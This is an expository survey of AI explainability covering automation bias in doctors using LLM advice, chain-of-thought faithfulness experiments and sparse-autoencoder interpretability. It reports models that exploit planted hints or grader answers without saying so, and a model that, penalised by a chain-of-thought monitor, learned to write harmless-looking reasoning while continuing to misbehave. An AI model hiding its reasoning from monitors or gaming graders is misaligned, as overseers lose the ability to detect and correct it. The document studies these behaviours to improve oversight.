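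*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested a way to help doctors decide when to be suspicious of a language model's advice. Seventy-two doctors with AI training received six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which again contained serious errors in three. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a red, amber or green light. Each rating was the average of ratings from three language models of different families. The doctors who saw this information scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others.

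This result is encouraging. The light helped by showing doctors where to look harder, without giving reasons for the advice. However, it works only if the other models don't share the error. In the study by Bolla and colleagues, pairs of models gave the same answer 81% of the time, so a green light is not independent confirmation.

Doctors can also make too little use of good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which doctors with access to a language model had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it, a difference that chance could explain. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

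*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, found no study that directly tested whether the fluency of language models causes these errors. Automation bias can be strong even without fluent text. In one experiment the review describes, 27 radiologists saw suggested categories for mammograms. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of the most experienced readers fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. The small effect of heat maps in the pneumonia experiment is consistent with this. The paper also reports that people defer to software more when its output is harder to check.

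These tests all used written cases or stored images, and doctors may be more careful with real patients. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a randomised trial in real consultations. The researchers trained a classifier to tell the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from the notes of those who didn't, and it did little better than chance. They take this as strong evidence that the doctors weren't copying the chatbot. The result counts against wholesale copying, but the researchers didn't plant errors, so the trial can't show what would have happened if the chatbot had been wrong.

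### Is checkable evidence enough?

One could argue that a doctor needs only the evidence for a model's advice, not what led the model to give it. A doctor who asks a colleague for advice can't inspect the colleague's brain, and people's accounts of their own reasoning are often wrong too. Whether apixaban is right for a patient depends on his risk of stroke and bleeding, whatever led the model to suggest it. In the altered record with zero points, a doctor who worked out the score would have rejected the advice without knowing that the earlier plan had influenced it. And since models' explanations often omit the real cause, adding them to the evidence could make the doctor's judgement worse.

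This argument is strong when the model makes a definite claim, the evidence is easy to find, and someone checks it. The trials cast doubt on the last condition. In *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care*, an interview study with American and Dutch doctors, some said they checked output against their own knowledge, a gut feeling or the model's references. The references made them feel secure, which is a risk if they check a reference's source without reading it.

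Even a careful doctor can check only what the model wrote. If the advice omits a rare but dangerous diagnosis, the doctor could find every reference accurate and still miss it. Where the medical literature is divided, a model could also cite good studies for either of two treatments, and a doctor who verified each citation would approve whichever one the model had picked. To find the evidence for the other treatment, the doctor would have to search the literature independently, losing most of the time the model had saved.

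Knowing the cause of an error would help predict where a model is likely to fail next, but a doctor can't easily find it from one patient's case. A hospital or developer can run the model on hundreds of altered records, as in the apixaban example, and discover that it copies earlier plans. The hospital or developer can then remove those plans from the input or warn the doctors. For individual decisions, checkable evidence is therefore more useful than the model's own account of its reasons, provided that someone else has tested what influences the model's advice.

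The fourth criterion doesn't clearly require that testing. In the mammogram example, the FDA expected doctors to see the key variables that influenced the recommendations. A developer could have a language model list such variables beside each answer. In its guidance, the FDA doesn't ask anyone to verify the list, but it does say that some developers may need usability testing to find out whether their software meets the criterion. Developers could use the trials' design for this, planting errors in the advice and counting how many the doctors catch. The FDA has not asked for planted errors or set a passing score.

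## The written reasoning of language models

A language model writes a chain of thought before its answer, so the reasoning can contribute to the answer, unlike a justification written afterward. Given a prompt x, the model draws the reasoning c from P(c | x) and then the answer y from P(y | x, c). Reasoning models are language models that developers have trained to write long chains of thought, largely by rewarding correct answers.

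The same formula shows how the reasoning can mislead. Because y depends on x as well as c, something in the prompt can change the answer directly rather than through the written steps. It can also change the steps without being mentioned in them. Researchers often rely on the steps anyway. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 papers on chains of thought. They estimate that 21.7% contain a method or safety argument that would fail if the text did not reflect the model's actual computation. Among medical AI papers, 14 of 35 contained one.

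### The hint experiment

Researchers plant hints because they can't usually compare a chain of thought with the model's true reasons, as Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, explain. The best-known experiment of this kind is *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. In outline:

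1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask the same question again with a hint in the prompt that points to a different option.
3. Keep only the cases where the answer moved to the hinted option.
4. Count how often the reasoning in those cases mentions the hint and relies on it.

Suppose, for example, that the researchers ask 100 questions and the model switches to the hinted answer on 40 of them. If its reasoning mentions the hint in 10 of those 40 cases, the faithfulness rate is 25%. The other 60 questions don't count, because the hint did not visibly affect the answer.

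Chen and colleagues used six kinds of hint. *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a replication on thirty models, gives their wording. In one, the user says they think the answer is X. Another adds an earlier reply in which the model seems to have already chosen X. A third puts a black square beside the correct option in ten worked examples and beside X in the real question. The remaining hints are a data field that lists X as the answer, grading code that accepts only X, and a message that the model has gained unauthorized access to the system and that X is correct.

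*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that when a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that included it, so length and detail don't show that the reasoning is complete.

Some answers would have changed to the hinted option even without the hint, because a model can answer the same question differently on a second try. Chen and colleagues correct for this by assuming that chance changes spread evenly over the options. According to the replication, this assumption fails when the hint is correct, since a model that got a question wrong the first time may get it right the second. Without any hint, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so about 15% of the time and Claude Opus 4.1 about 31%. Wrong hints avoid this problem because a model that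 corrects its own mistake does not move to the hinted option.

### Different hints, models and judges

Young repeated the experiment on 12 reasoning models with 498 questions, using only wrong hints. The five kinds of hint added as text changed a model's answer 10,276 times. Young then checked the reasoning in two ways. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the answer depended on the hint. In the other, software searched for telltale phrases, and three other language models voted on the cases where it found none.

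| Hint | Answers moved | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to search and vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata contains this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
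| Someone took this answer from the key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The models' scores, as counted by Claude Sonnet 4, ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained little of this variation, and two models with 32 billion parameters scored 56.3% and 81.0%.

The two columns differ most for the professor, probably because the search counts any reasoning that cites the professor's opinion, even if the answer did not depend on it. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) concludes from such differences that faithfulness is not an objective property of a model. That seems too strong, since both methods ranked Seed-1.6-Flash last. But one method ranked Qwen3.5-27B seventh and the other ranked it first, so small differences between models mean little.

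The choice of judge may also explain part of the large gap between DeepSeek-R1's scores, which were 74.8% in Young's study and 39% in the original. Young's hints were also more explicit, and the model may have changed between the studies. The thirty-model replication didn't reproduce the 39% either when Claude Opus 4.8 was the judge, but it came close when the older Claude 3 Opus judged the same transcripts.

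One of those transcripts shows how hard the judgement can be. R1 worked through a contract-law question, chose B, and added that the metadata confirmed B. Claude 3 Opus counted this as reliance on the hint. Claude Opus 4.8 did not, because the legal argument led to B without the hint, but R1 had given a different answer before the hint was added.

The figures of 25% and 39% are therefore specific to two models, one set of hints and one way of judging. The basic finding doesn't depend on them, because even at 74.8%, R1's reasoning didn't acknowledge the hint in about a quarter of the cases where its answer had changed to match it.

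Young also searched the final answers, which are often all that a user sees. In a rough keyword count, the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young interprets this as systematic suppression, though models may have learned to leave their reasoning out of short replies. Either way, the final answer alone is a much poorer record than the reasoning.

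### The effect of further training

Training for reasoning seems to improve faithfulness at first. Chua and Evans found that DeepSeek-R1 mentioned hints 59% of the time, compared with 7% for the non-reasoning model DeepSeek-V3. But according to Young, when Chen and colleagues continued to reward a model for correct answers, its faithfulness improved modestly and then levelled off. When training led models to exploit hints to earn reward, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

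This is not very surprising, because the reward depends on the answer, and mentioning the hint doesn't increase the reward. *Unfaithful chain-of-thought as nudged reasoning* suggests that most sentences in a chain of thought are there because they help the model reach an answer, and that unhelpful information may never appear.

Training a model to produce acceptable reasoning can make that reasoning misleading. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment by Baker and colleagues in which training penalised a model when a monitor flagged its chain of thought. The model learned to write harmless-looking reasoning while continuing to misbehave. A company that trains a model until its reasoning satisfies the compliance department could get the same result.

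### Tests without hints in the question

The hint experiment developed from *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), by Turpin and colleagues. As Barez and colleagues describe it, the team reordered the options in a prompt so that the correct choice always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked that letter even when it was wrong, and their reasoning never mentioned the pattern. Accuracy fell by as much as 36%.

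In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) altered the model's reasoning instead of the question. They cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked for an answer. If that answer matched the one given after the full reasoning, the model probably didn't need the remaining sentences. They also inserted mistakes and let the model continue. In one question, 30% of a fictional people own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so the answer is 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the reasoning, the model calculated 6% and picked a wrong option, so its answer evidently depended on the written numbers.

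The written reasoning changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions, most of which the model could answer without it. On most tasks, larger models relied less on the reasoning. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) describes later research in which model size mattered less than how much computation a problem required and whether the model had been trained to reason.

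These tests show whether the text affects the answer. But Barez and colleagues note that a chain of thought with a missing or altered step may be unlike anything the model would write, so the model's reaction to it may be weak evidence of how the model behaves in normal use.

Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for contradictions that arise without a planted hint. Suppose a model answers yes both when asked whether river A is longer than river B and when asked whether B is longer than A. If it supports each answer with plausible facts, at least one of the arguments must be wrong, and a general bias towards "yes" may have produced both. The researchers found such patterns across 15 leading models, and the patterns pointed to biases tied to the form of the question. They think several lines of evidence count against the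 alternative explanation that the models recalled different facts each time.

### When the answer needs the written steps

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, accepts that chains of thought leave things out but disputes that this makes them useless. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) compares a chain of thought to a scratchpad. Someone who multiplies two four-digit numbers by hand has to write down intermediate results, so the scratchpad shows much of the calculation, while someone who adds two and two has no reason to write anything.

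Most hint experiments resemble the second case. A model does not need to work anything out to use a field that gives the answer as B, and METR confirmed that the models it tested could use three of Anthropic's hints without writing anything. METR therefore built 131 clues of varying difficulty, including one that gave the answer as the number of characters in a Latin sentence plus 4,002. It used mathematics problems that had whole-number answers and that the model had failed in all ten attempts, so a correct answer almost certainly came from the clue.

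METR examined 21,272 runs with clues that the models could not use without writing out their reasoning. It found only three in which the reasoning plausibly omitted both the main steps and any mention of the clue. This agrees with Lanham's results, where the written reasoning mattered most for algebra. A later replication on 11 models, *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, also found unfaithful use of clues mostly where the clues were simple. It could not determine whether models were unable to decode the harder clues or were less inclined to follow them.

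METR's standard lets reasoning pass even if it gives a false source for its numbers, which matters for record-keeping. In METR's example, the clue reads "answer is 7 + 8 * 2". If the model claims it saw in a dream that it should multiply 8 by 2, and then adds 7, the reasoning passes because it shows the calculation. Showing the calculation is enough for someone who only wants to catch the model using a clue. The models did not reliably pass the stricter test of whether the reasoning mentioned the clue, even when the clues were complex.

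METR also tested whether a reader could tell that a model had used a clue, by giving OpenAI's o3 the question and the reasoning but not the clue. o3 correctly identified 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and 96.2% of those that did not. Detection stayed at about 99% for clues so simple that the model never needed to write about them, so the reasoning was informative even when it did not mention the clue.

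This performance may not carry over to ordinary decisions. METR used a special prompt to make the models follow the clues reliably, and it worried that the prompt might also make them mention the clues more often, although its attempts to elicit concealment did not change the results much. A more serious problem is that the questions were beyond the models' ability, so an honest attempt would look very different from an answer taken from a clue. That difference may be missing in loan decisions, because a language model, like a loan officer, can write a respectable argument for approving or refusing many applications.

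False alarms would matter too. Suppose an improper factor decided 10 of 1,000 loan applications. With the same accuracy, the detector would catch nearly all 10 but also flag about 38 of the other 990, so most of the flagged decisions would be sound.

### Unfaithful or only incomplete?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the hint experiment doesn't distinguish incomplete explanations from false ones. A network computes many things in parallel, and a short text can't include them all. A chain of thought that omits the hint is incomplete, but it may still correctly describe the other things that influenced the answer.

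They tested this on three small models whose reasoning omitted the hint in at least 80% of the cases where the answer changed. When they replaced that reasoning with three dots, the answer often changed, in up to 60% of cases for one model and type of hint. The reasoning had therefore contributed to the answer without mentioning the hint.

Zaman and Srivastava also measured how much of a hint's influence passes through the written reasoning. They had the model write its reasoning with the hint present, then tested how that reasoning affected the answer when the hint was removed. If the answer still moved towards the hinted option, the reasoning carried the influence. They found that the reasoning often carried part of it, even when it never mentioned the hint.

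This is good evidence that the text affects the model's answer, but it is less reassuring about what a reader can learn from the text. If a professor's opinion leads a model to write a one-sided argument, and the argument then determines the answer, the argument is a real cause, but the reader sees no sign that the opinion shaped it. Barez and colleagues cite a trigonometry problem given with the hint that the answer was 4. The model worked backwards and invented an intermediate value of 0.8 to arrive at 4, so its text was false as well as incomplete.

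In a further experiment, Zaman and Srivastava sampled many chains of thought for the same question. With the professor hint, one model had a chance of almost 90% of mentioning the hint at least once in 16 attempts. They take this as a sign that brevity explains many of the omissions. If each attempt mentions the hint with probability p, the chance of at least one mention in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

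If a single trace has only a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance that at least one of 16 independent traces mentions it is 89%. Someone with a single trace could therefore still miss the hint most of the time. More attempts made little difference for the hints in metadata or black squares, which suggests that some omissions have causes other than brevity.

Part of the dispute is over whether to call incomplete reasoning unfaithful. Barez and colleagues do, because they require faithful reasoning to be sound and complete, each step to matter to the answer, and the answer to depend on the reasoning. Complete reasoning, in their sense, includes all the critical causes of the answer but not every internal operation. A hint that changes the answer is surely a critical cause. Written reasoning that omits the hint therefore lacks something important, whether or not we call it unfaithful,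 but the omission doesn't show that the rest of the reasoning is false.

### Measurements on newer models

In several 2025 reports on new models, Anthropic said that the hint experiment no longer worked well because the models rarely followed the hints. In the thirty-model replication, however, all ten Claude models still followed them, including the recent Claude Fable 5, although less often than the models in the original experiment, especially when the hint was wrong. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models followed wrong hints relatively often and rarely mentioned them.

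All thirty models were more likely to acknowledge a wrong hint than a correct one. The median gap was 34 percentage points, and it was still 19 points after the researchers dropped questions that the model sometimes answered correctly without help. An independent argument may be easier to build for a correct option, which would make citing the hint less necessary. Software carried out the replication under human direction, and the human author is about 85% confident in the basic conclusions.

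Outsiders see only a summary of the reasoning for many of the newest models, including all the GPT and Gemini models tested. The full reasoning may mention a hint that the summary leaves out. Summaries can also make monitoring harder. METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) found that access to reasoning traces raised the rate at which monitors caught GPT-5 doing a hidden task by more than 50 percentage points. Access helped much less with Claude Sonnet 4.5, possibly because its traces were summaries.

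Monitorability is the degree to which someone can detect a model's behaviour from what it writes and does, even if the writing is incomplete. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* found that most leading reasoning models were fairly but not perfectly monitorable. Monitors did much better with the chain of thought than with actions and outputs alone, and longer reasoning also improved monitorability. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that monitorability fell from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra.

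### Using a trace as a record

Suppose a lender's language model reads a self-employed applicant's bank statements and letter, and refuses the loan. The lender gives an auditor the reasoning trace, which cites a fall in income and a weak explanation for it. The auditor suspects that the applicant's address also played a part.

The auditor first has to find out whether the trace is the full reasoning, a summary of it, or an explanation the model wrote after the decision. If the full reasoning cites the address as a ground for refusal, the auditor has a strong reason to investigate. If it doesn't mention the address, the auditor has learned little. Suppose, for illustration, that the address influenced 20 of 100 refusals and the reasoning reveals such influence a quarter of the time. Five traces then mention the address. It also influenced 15 of the other 95, so the lack of a mention lowers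 the chance of influence only from 20% to 16%. If the reasoning revealed the influence 90% of the time, the chance would fall to about 2%, but the auditor can't assume that a rate measured on exam questions applies to loans.

The calculations in the trace are more useful. If the model added up twelve months of deposits and divided the total by twelve, the auditor can compare each figure with the bank statements. The model probably needed the written sum to get the average, so this part of the trace likely reflects what it did. But the model could have judged the letter unconvincing before writing anything, so the trace may not show how it reached that judgement.

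The lender can test the suspicion about the address by rerunning the application many times with only the address changed. This requires the exact prompt, documents, model version and settings, so the lender should keep them with the trace. If the lender can also feed partial reasoning back into the model, it can cut the trace off before the sentence about the letter and have the model continue from there. If the model still refuses the application almost every time, that sentence probably wasn't necessary for the refusal. The letter itself may still have been a reason, because it remains in the prompt. The lender would have to rerun the application with a more convincing letter to test that.

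## Reading the internal features of language and genome models

If the vendor allows it, an auditor who distrusts a model's written reasoning can examine its activations, the numbers that pass from one layer of the network to the next. If an applicant's address influenced a refusal, the influence must have passed through these numbers, whether or not it appears in the written reasoning. But a layer of a large model produces thousands of unlabeled numbers for every token. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out what they represent. They have applied the field's best-known tool, the sparse autoencoder, to language models and to models that generate DNA. With the DNA models, they can compare the results with what biologists already know about genomes.

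### Why single neurons are hard to read

Interpreting a model by checking what activates each neuron often fails because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. The leading explanation is *superposition*. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) describes this as the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction, meaning a particular mixture of neurons.

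Suppose a layer has only two neurons but represents three features:

| Feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pregnancy | 1 | 0 |
| Money | 0 | 1 |
| French text | 0.6 | 0.8 |

A text that activates the French feature with a strength of 2 gives readings of 1.2 and 1.6. Someone who looks only at neuron 1 can't tell whether the text is about pregnancy or in French. The network can usually handle this overlap because most features are inactive at any moment.

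### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. Its encoder turns an activation x, a list of n numbers, into m feature strengths f₁ … f_m, where m is much larger than n. Its decoder then tries to rebuild the activation by adding up learned directions d₁ … d_m, each multiplied by its strength:

x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_m d_m

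Training adjusts the encoder and the directions to minimise the average, over many activations, of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|f₁| + |f₂| + … + |f_m|)

The first term is the squared difference between the activation and its reconstruction. The second is a penalty on the total strength of the features, weighted by λ. The penalty pushes most strengths to zero, so a person has to read only a few features for each token. Some versions drop the penalty and keep a fixed number of the strongest features.

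In the two-neuron example, French at a strength of 2 reconstructs the readings 1.2 and 1.6 exactly, and so does pregnancy at 1.2 plus money at 1.6. The penalty is 2λ for the first and 2.8λ for the second, so training pushes the autoencoder towards French. If the text was actually an English letter about the cost of a pregnancy, the autoencoder would identify the wrong features. The penalty favours short descriptions, but the shortest description is not necessarily the one the network uses.

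### How a feature gets its label

Training produces features as numbered directions without names. *From Input to Output* (2026) describes two ways to label them. Input-side methods collect the passages that activate a feature most strongly and identify what they have in common, now often with the help of a language model. Output-side methods examine how a feature affects the model's output, for instance by strengthening it and recording which words become more likely. Input-side methods require scanning a large body of text, which is a lot of computation to label only a few features. Output-side methods have lacked good ways to refine a wrong first guess.

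A feature can get one label from the text that activates it and a different label from what the model writes when the feature is strengthened. For example, a feature that is active on passages about pregnancy might, when strengthened, make the model write about blood pressure. An auditor who wants to know what influenced an answer needs the second kind of evidence, because the first shows only when the feature is active. *From Input to Output* proposes an automated agent that produces both kinds.

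### How a model added 36 and 59

A list of active features still doesn't show how one leads to another. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers introduced attribution graphs for this purpose. They build one roughly as follows:

1. Train a partial replacement for the network, made of sparse features similar to an autoencoder's.
2. Run it on one prompt, with the attention fixed as it was in the original model, and add a correction for whatever the replacement gets wrong.
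3. Calculate how much each active feature adds to each later feature and to the output.
4. Remove the weak links and group related features.
5. Alter some of these features in the original model and check that the output changes as the graph predicts.

Anthropic's post *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku used two parallel paths to add 36 and 59. One estimated the sum at about 92. The other used the last digits, 6 and 9, to work out the sum's exact last digit, 5. Together they gave 95, the only number near 92 that ends in 5.

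When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it said it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens, as taught in schools. This method is correct, but the graph showed that Claude had used a different one. Claude probably learned to explain addition from text written by people, and learned to do addition separately, by getting sums right. The reason given for the apixaban advice was likewise sound but did not cause the advice.

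Attribution graphs can also provide evidence that a model did more than make a superficial association. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) discusses an example from the same research. The prompt described a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant and had severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache and nausea, and asked which other symptom to ask about. Claude chose visual disturbances. The graph contained features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt never mentioned, and these features led to the answer, which suggests that Claude had not merely associated headaches with eyesight. When the researchers suppressed these features, Claude's first choice changed to decreased appetite, a sign of the other likely diagnosis, a disorder of the biliary system. This experiment gives the explanation a causal basis, which the models' own medical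 explanations lacked.

Claude and Meta's much smaller Llama 3.1 8B take similar steps when asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Both first activate features for Texas and then ones for Austin, according to *ADAG* (2026). Researchers had found these steps by reading graphs by hand, and Anthropic reported that a person needed a few hours to understand the graph for a prompt of only tens of words. *ADAG* automates the reading by grouping features with similar causes and effects and having a language model describe each group.

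The graphs leave out a lot. Because step 2 fixes the attention, a graph doesn't show why the model attended to the word "headache". Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) reports that the method gave the researchers satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from the successes. If a graph shows no path from the address to the refusal, the auditor therefore has only weak evidence that the address didn't affect the refusal.

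### Features in a model that generates DNA

Evo 2 works much like a language model, but its tokens are the four letters of DNA. The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, developed versions with 7 billion and 40 billion parameters, which can process up to a million letters at a time. Evo 2 learned from genomes across all domains of life, without labels showing where the genes were.

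Goodfire trained an autoencoder on the smaller version of Evo 2. The autoencoder turns the 4,096 numbers at layer 26 into 32,768 features, according to *Screening of Biosecurity Features in Metagenomic Data with Evo 2 Probes* (2026). Goodfire's *Interpreting Evo 2* describes features for exon–intron boundaries, where the protein-coding parts of a gene meet the parts that the cell cuts out. ScienceBlog also reports features for the sites where regulatory proteins bind to DNA and for the folded structure of proteins. Another feature, number 19746, tends to be active on prophages, which are viral DNA inserted into a bacterium's genome.

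Biologists have already marked many of these elements in public databases, so researchers can check a label position by position. They choose a threshold above which a feature counts as active and compute

precision = marked positions where the feature is active / all positions where it is active

recall = marked positions where the feature is active / all marked positions

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

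If a database marks 1,000 positions and a feature is active on 900, of which 720 are marked, the feature's precision is 0.80 (720/900), its recall is 0.72 (720/1,000) and its F1 score is about 0.76. Arc Institute's *Evo Mechanistic Interpretability Visualizer* ranks features this way using 100 bacterial genomes, and many have very high F1 scores. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Structure in Small Gene Language Models* (2025) applied the same measures to another DNA model, HyenaDNA, using known binding sites on human chromosome 14.

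A feature can still score high by chance. If only one in a thousand unrelated features matched an annotation, about 33 of the 32,768 would, and a researcher who picked the best match would find one of them. To avoid this, researchers can choose the feature on one set of genomes and score it on another. *Screening of Biosecurity Features in Metagenomic Data with Evo 2 Probes* selected and displayed its features on the same data, so it calls them candidate associations instead of validated features.

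*LAMBDA* (Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues, 2026) independently tested the prophage feature on 80 bacterial genomes containing 386 verified prophages. It used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for chance. The feature averaged 0.636, compared with 0.680 for a classifier trained on Evo 2's activations with labelled examples and about 0.79 for the best conventional program. That is impressive for a feature that emerged without labels, although people needed annotations to identify it. Its performance varied widely, because it marked prophages cleanly in some genomes but was noisy or active in the wrong places in others.

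New findings are harder to check. If a feature is active where the database marks nothing, the database may be incomplete, the feature may be wrong, or its label may be too narrow. Lindsey and colleagues faced this problem with 305 unmarked regions that at least two of their tested models had flagged as possible prophages. They reviewed each one by hand, looking for genes that a virus would need:

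| Verdict | Regions |
|---|---|
| Likely phage | 22 |
| Possible phage | 92 |
| Weak phage signal | 113 |
| Genomic island, or related mobile element | 47 |
| Unlikely phage | 31 |

Only 7% were likely phages (viruses of bacteria). Lindsey and colleagues think most of the others are real mobile elements, stretches of DNA that move between genomes and resemble prophages. If so, what the models detect may be closer to "inserted DNA" than to "virus". The scores against known prophages couldn't have shown this alone, because they count detections of other mobile elements as errors. The review relied on genes that biologists already associate with viruses, so it would have been less useful for identifying something entirely new. Laboratory work would still have to establish whether such a feature reveals anything about nature.

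Features can also match known biology without capturing how genes are regulated. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) trained autoencoders on all 18 layers of Geneformer, a model of gene activity in single cells. Of the 82,525 features that were ever active, 43,241 (52.4%) matched at least one entry in five biological databases. But the features contained little regulatory logic, meaning information about which genes switch others on or off. A model can group genes that appear together without representing what controls them, so a count of matched features doesn't show whether the model has learned regulation.

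### What the reconstruction loses

An autoencoder never reconstructs a model's activations exactly, and the part it misses is left unlabeled. Researchers can measure the loss by running the model with the reconstruction in place of the real activation. When OpenAI's researchers did this to GPT-4 in 2024, using an autoencoder with 16 million features, the model performed about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. That is a large loss, and many of the abilities people care about may depend on the missing part.

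Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee the right features either. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, tested four leading types of autoencoder on artificial activations built from known features. Three of them accounted for about 71% of the variance in the activations but recovered only 7–9% of the true features. This can happen because, as in the two-neuron example, several sets of directions can add up to the same numbers. Autoencoders might recover more of the features in real models, but nobody can check because those features are unknown.

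In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap and colleagues (2025) ran a version of the scrambling test that several heat-map methods had failed. They trained autoencoders on language models with random weights, and an automated labelling system rated the resulting features about as interpretable as those from trained models. A readable label is therefore not evidence of something the model learned. A random network still passes along which word it received, so an autoencoder can find a feature for the word "bank" even though the network has learned nothing about banks.

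Genome models have the same problem to a lesser degree. Lindsey and colleagues trained simple classifiers to tell viral from bacterial DNA using the activations of several models. The classifier for Nucleotide Transformer scored 0.583 when the model had random weights and 0.951 after the model was trained. For GENERanno, the score rose from 0.418 to 0.979. Training helped a great deal, but anyone who credits a model with discovering a biological concept should first subtract the score of a random network.

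### Comparison with simpler methods

Autoencoders have also done poorly on practical tasks. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, reported in 2025 on attempts to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. The test prompts differed in kind from the training prompts, so a detector that had learned superficial cues would fail. They compared detectors built on autoencoder features with linear probes. A linear probe is a weighted sum of the raw activations,

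score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_n x_n + b

with weights w and a constant b fitted to labelled examples. The probes were cheaper and did better, and partly because of this the team gave basic research on autoencoders a lower priority.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, looked for conditions that would favour autoencoders, such as scarce data or wrong labels. On average across datasets, simple logistic regression on the raw activations beat autoencoders in every condition. Autoencoders seemed good at spotting spurious correlations and poor-quality datasets, but simpler methods achieved similar results. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, the researchers write that promising early results repeatedly misled them, and that each advantage disappeared once they found a strong method to compare against. The negative result is more credible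 because they had wanted autoencoders to win.

*Position*, a 2026 ICML paper by Peng, Movva and colleagues, argues that these were the wrong tasks. A probe needs labelled examples, so someone must already have named the concept. The paper argues that autoencoders are better for discovering concepts that nobody thought to look for. This fits most of the evidence. An auditor who suspects that an applicant's address affects the decision can change the address and rerun the application, which is easier and more conclusive than using an autoencoder. If the auditor has no specific suspicion, a list of autoencoder features that are unusually active in refused applications might suggest one.

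Despite this distinction, autoencoders still need to be compared with other methods. In an exercise at Anthropic, teams searched for an objective that researchers had secretly trained into a model. Autoencoders helped, but ordinary semantic search, which finds texts by meaning, was also a good baseline. A wrong label also does the most damage in discovery, because there is no annotation to check it against.

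### Several circuits for one behaviour

Suppose the features are right. The account of how they combine may still not be unique. Méloux and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough for them to list every candidate explanation. The networks computed simple logical functions such as "exactly one of a and b is true". There are at least two ways to do that:

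- (a or b) and not (a and b)
- (a and not b) or (b and not a)

Both give the same answer for all four possible inputs, so testing inputs and outputs can't show which one a network uses. Looking inside the network didn't settle it either. Several different circuits, meaning subsets of the network's connections, reproduced the full network's behaviour, and a single circuit could have several logical interpretations. Méloux and colleagues also tried the opposite approach, starting from a candidate algorithm and testing by intervention whether some part of the network carried out each step, and found that several incompatible algorithms passed.

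They acknowledge that uniqueness may not matter to someone who only wants to predict and control a model. An engineer who suppresses a circuit and sees the bad behaviour stop has what they need, even if suppressing another circuit would have worked as well. But a court that asks for the procedure "actually applied" wants to know which one the model used. It is also unclear how often this problem arises in large models. More competing explanations could fit a large model, but there are also far more inputs that might distinguish between them.

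### The 2026 impossibility proof

Better tools might reduce all these problems. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, argue that no tool can remove them. They prove that four conditions can't all hold together:

1. The task is complex.
2. The model performs it well.
3. People can interpret the explanation.
4. The explanation is completely faithful.

The proof applies to explanations of any form, including accounts of a model's internal states, whereas the impossibility theorem for attributions covers only SHAP and similar methods.

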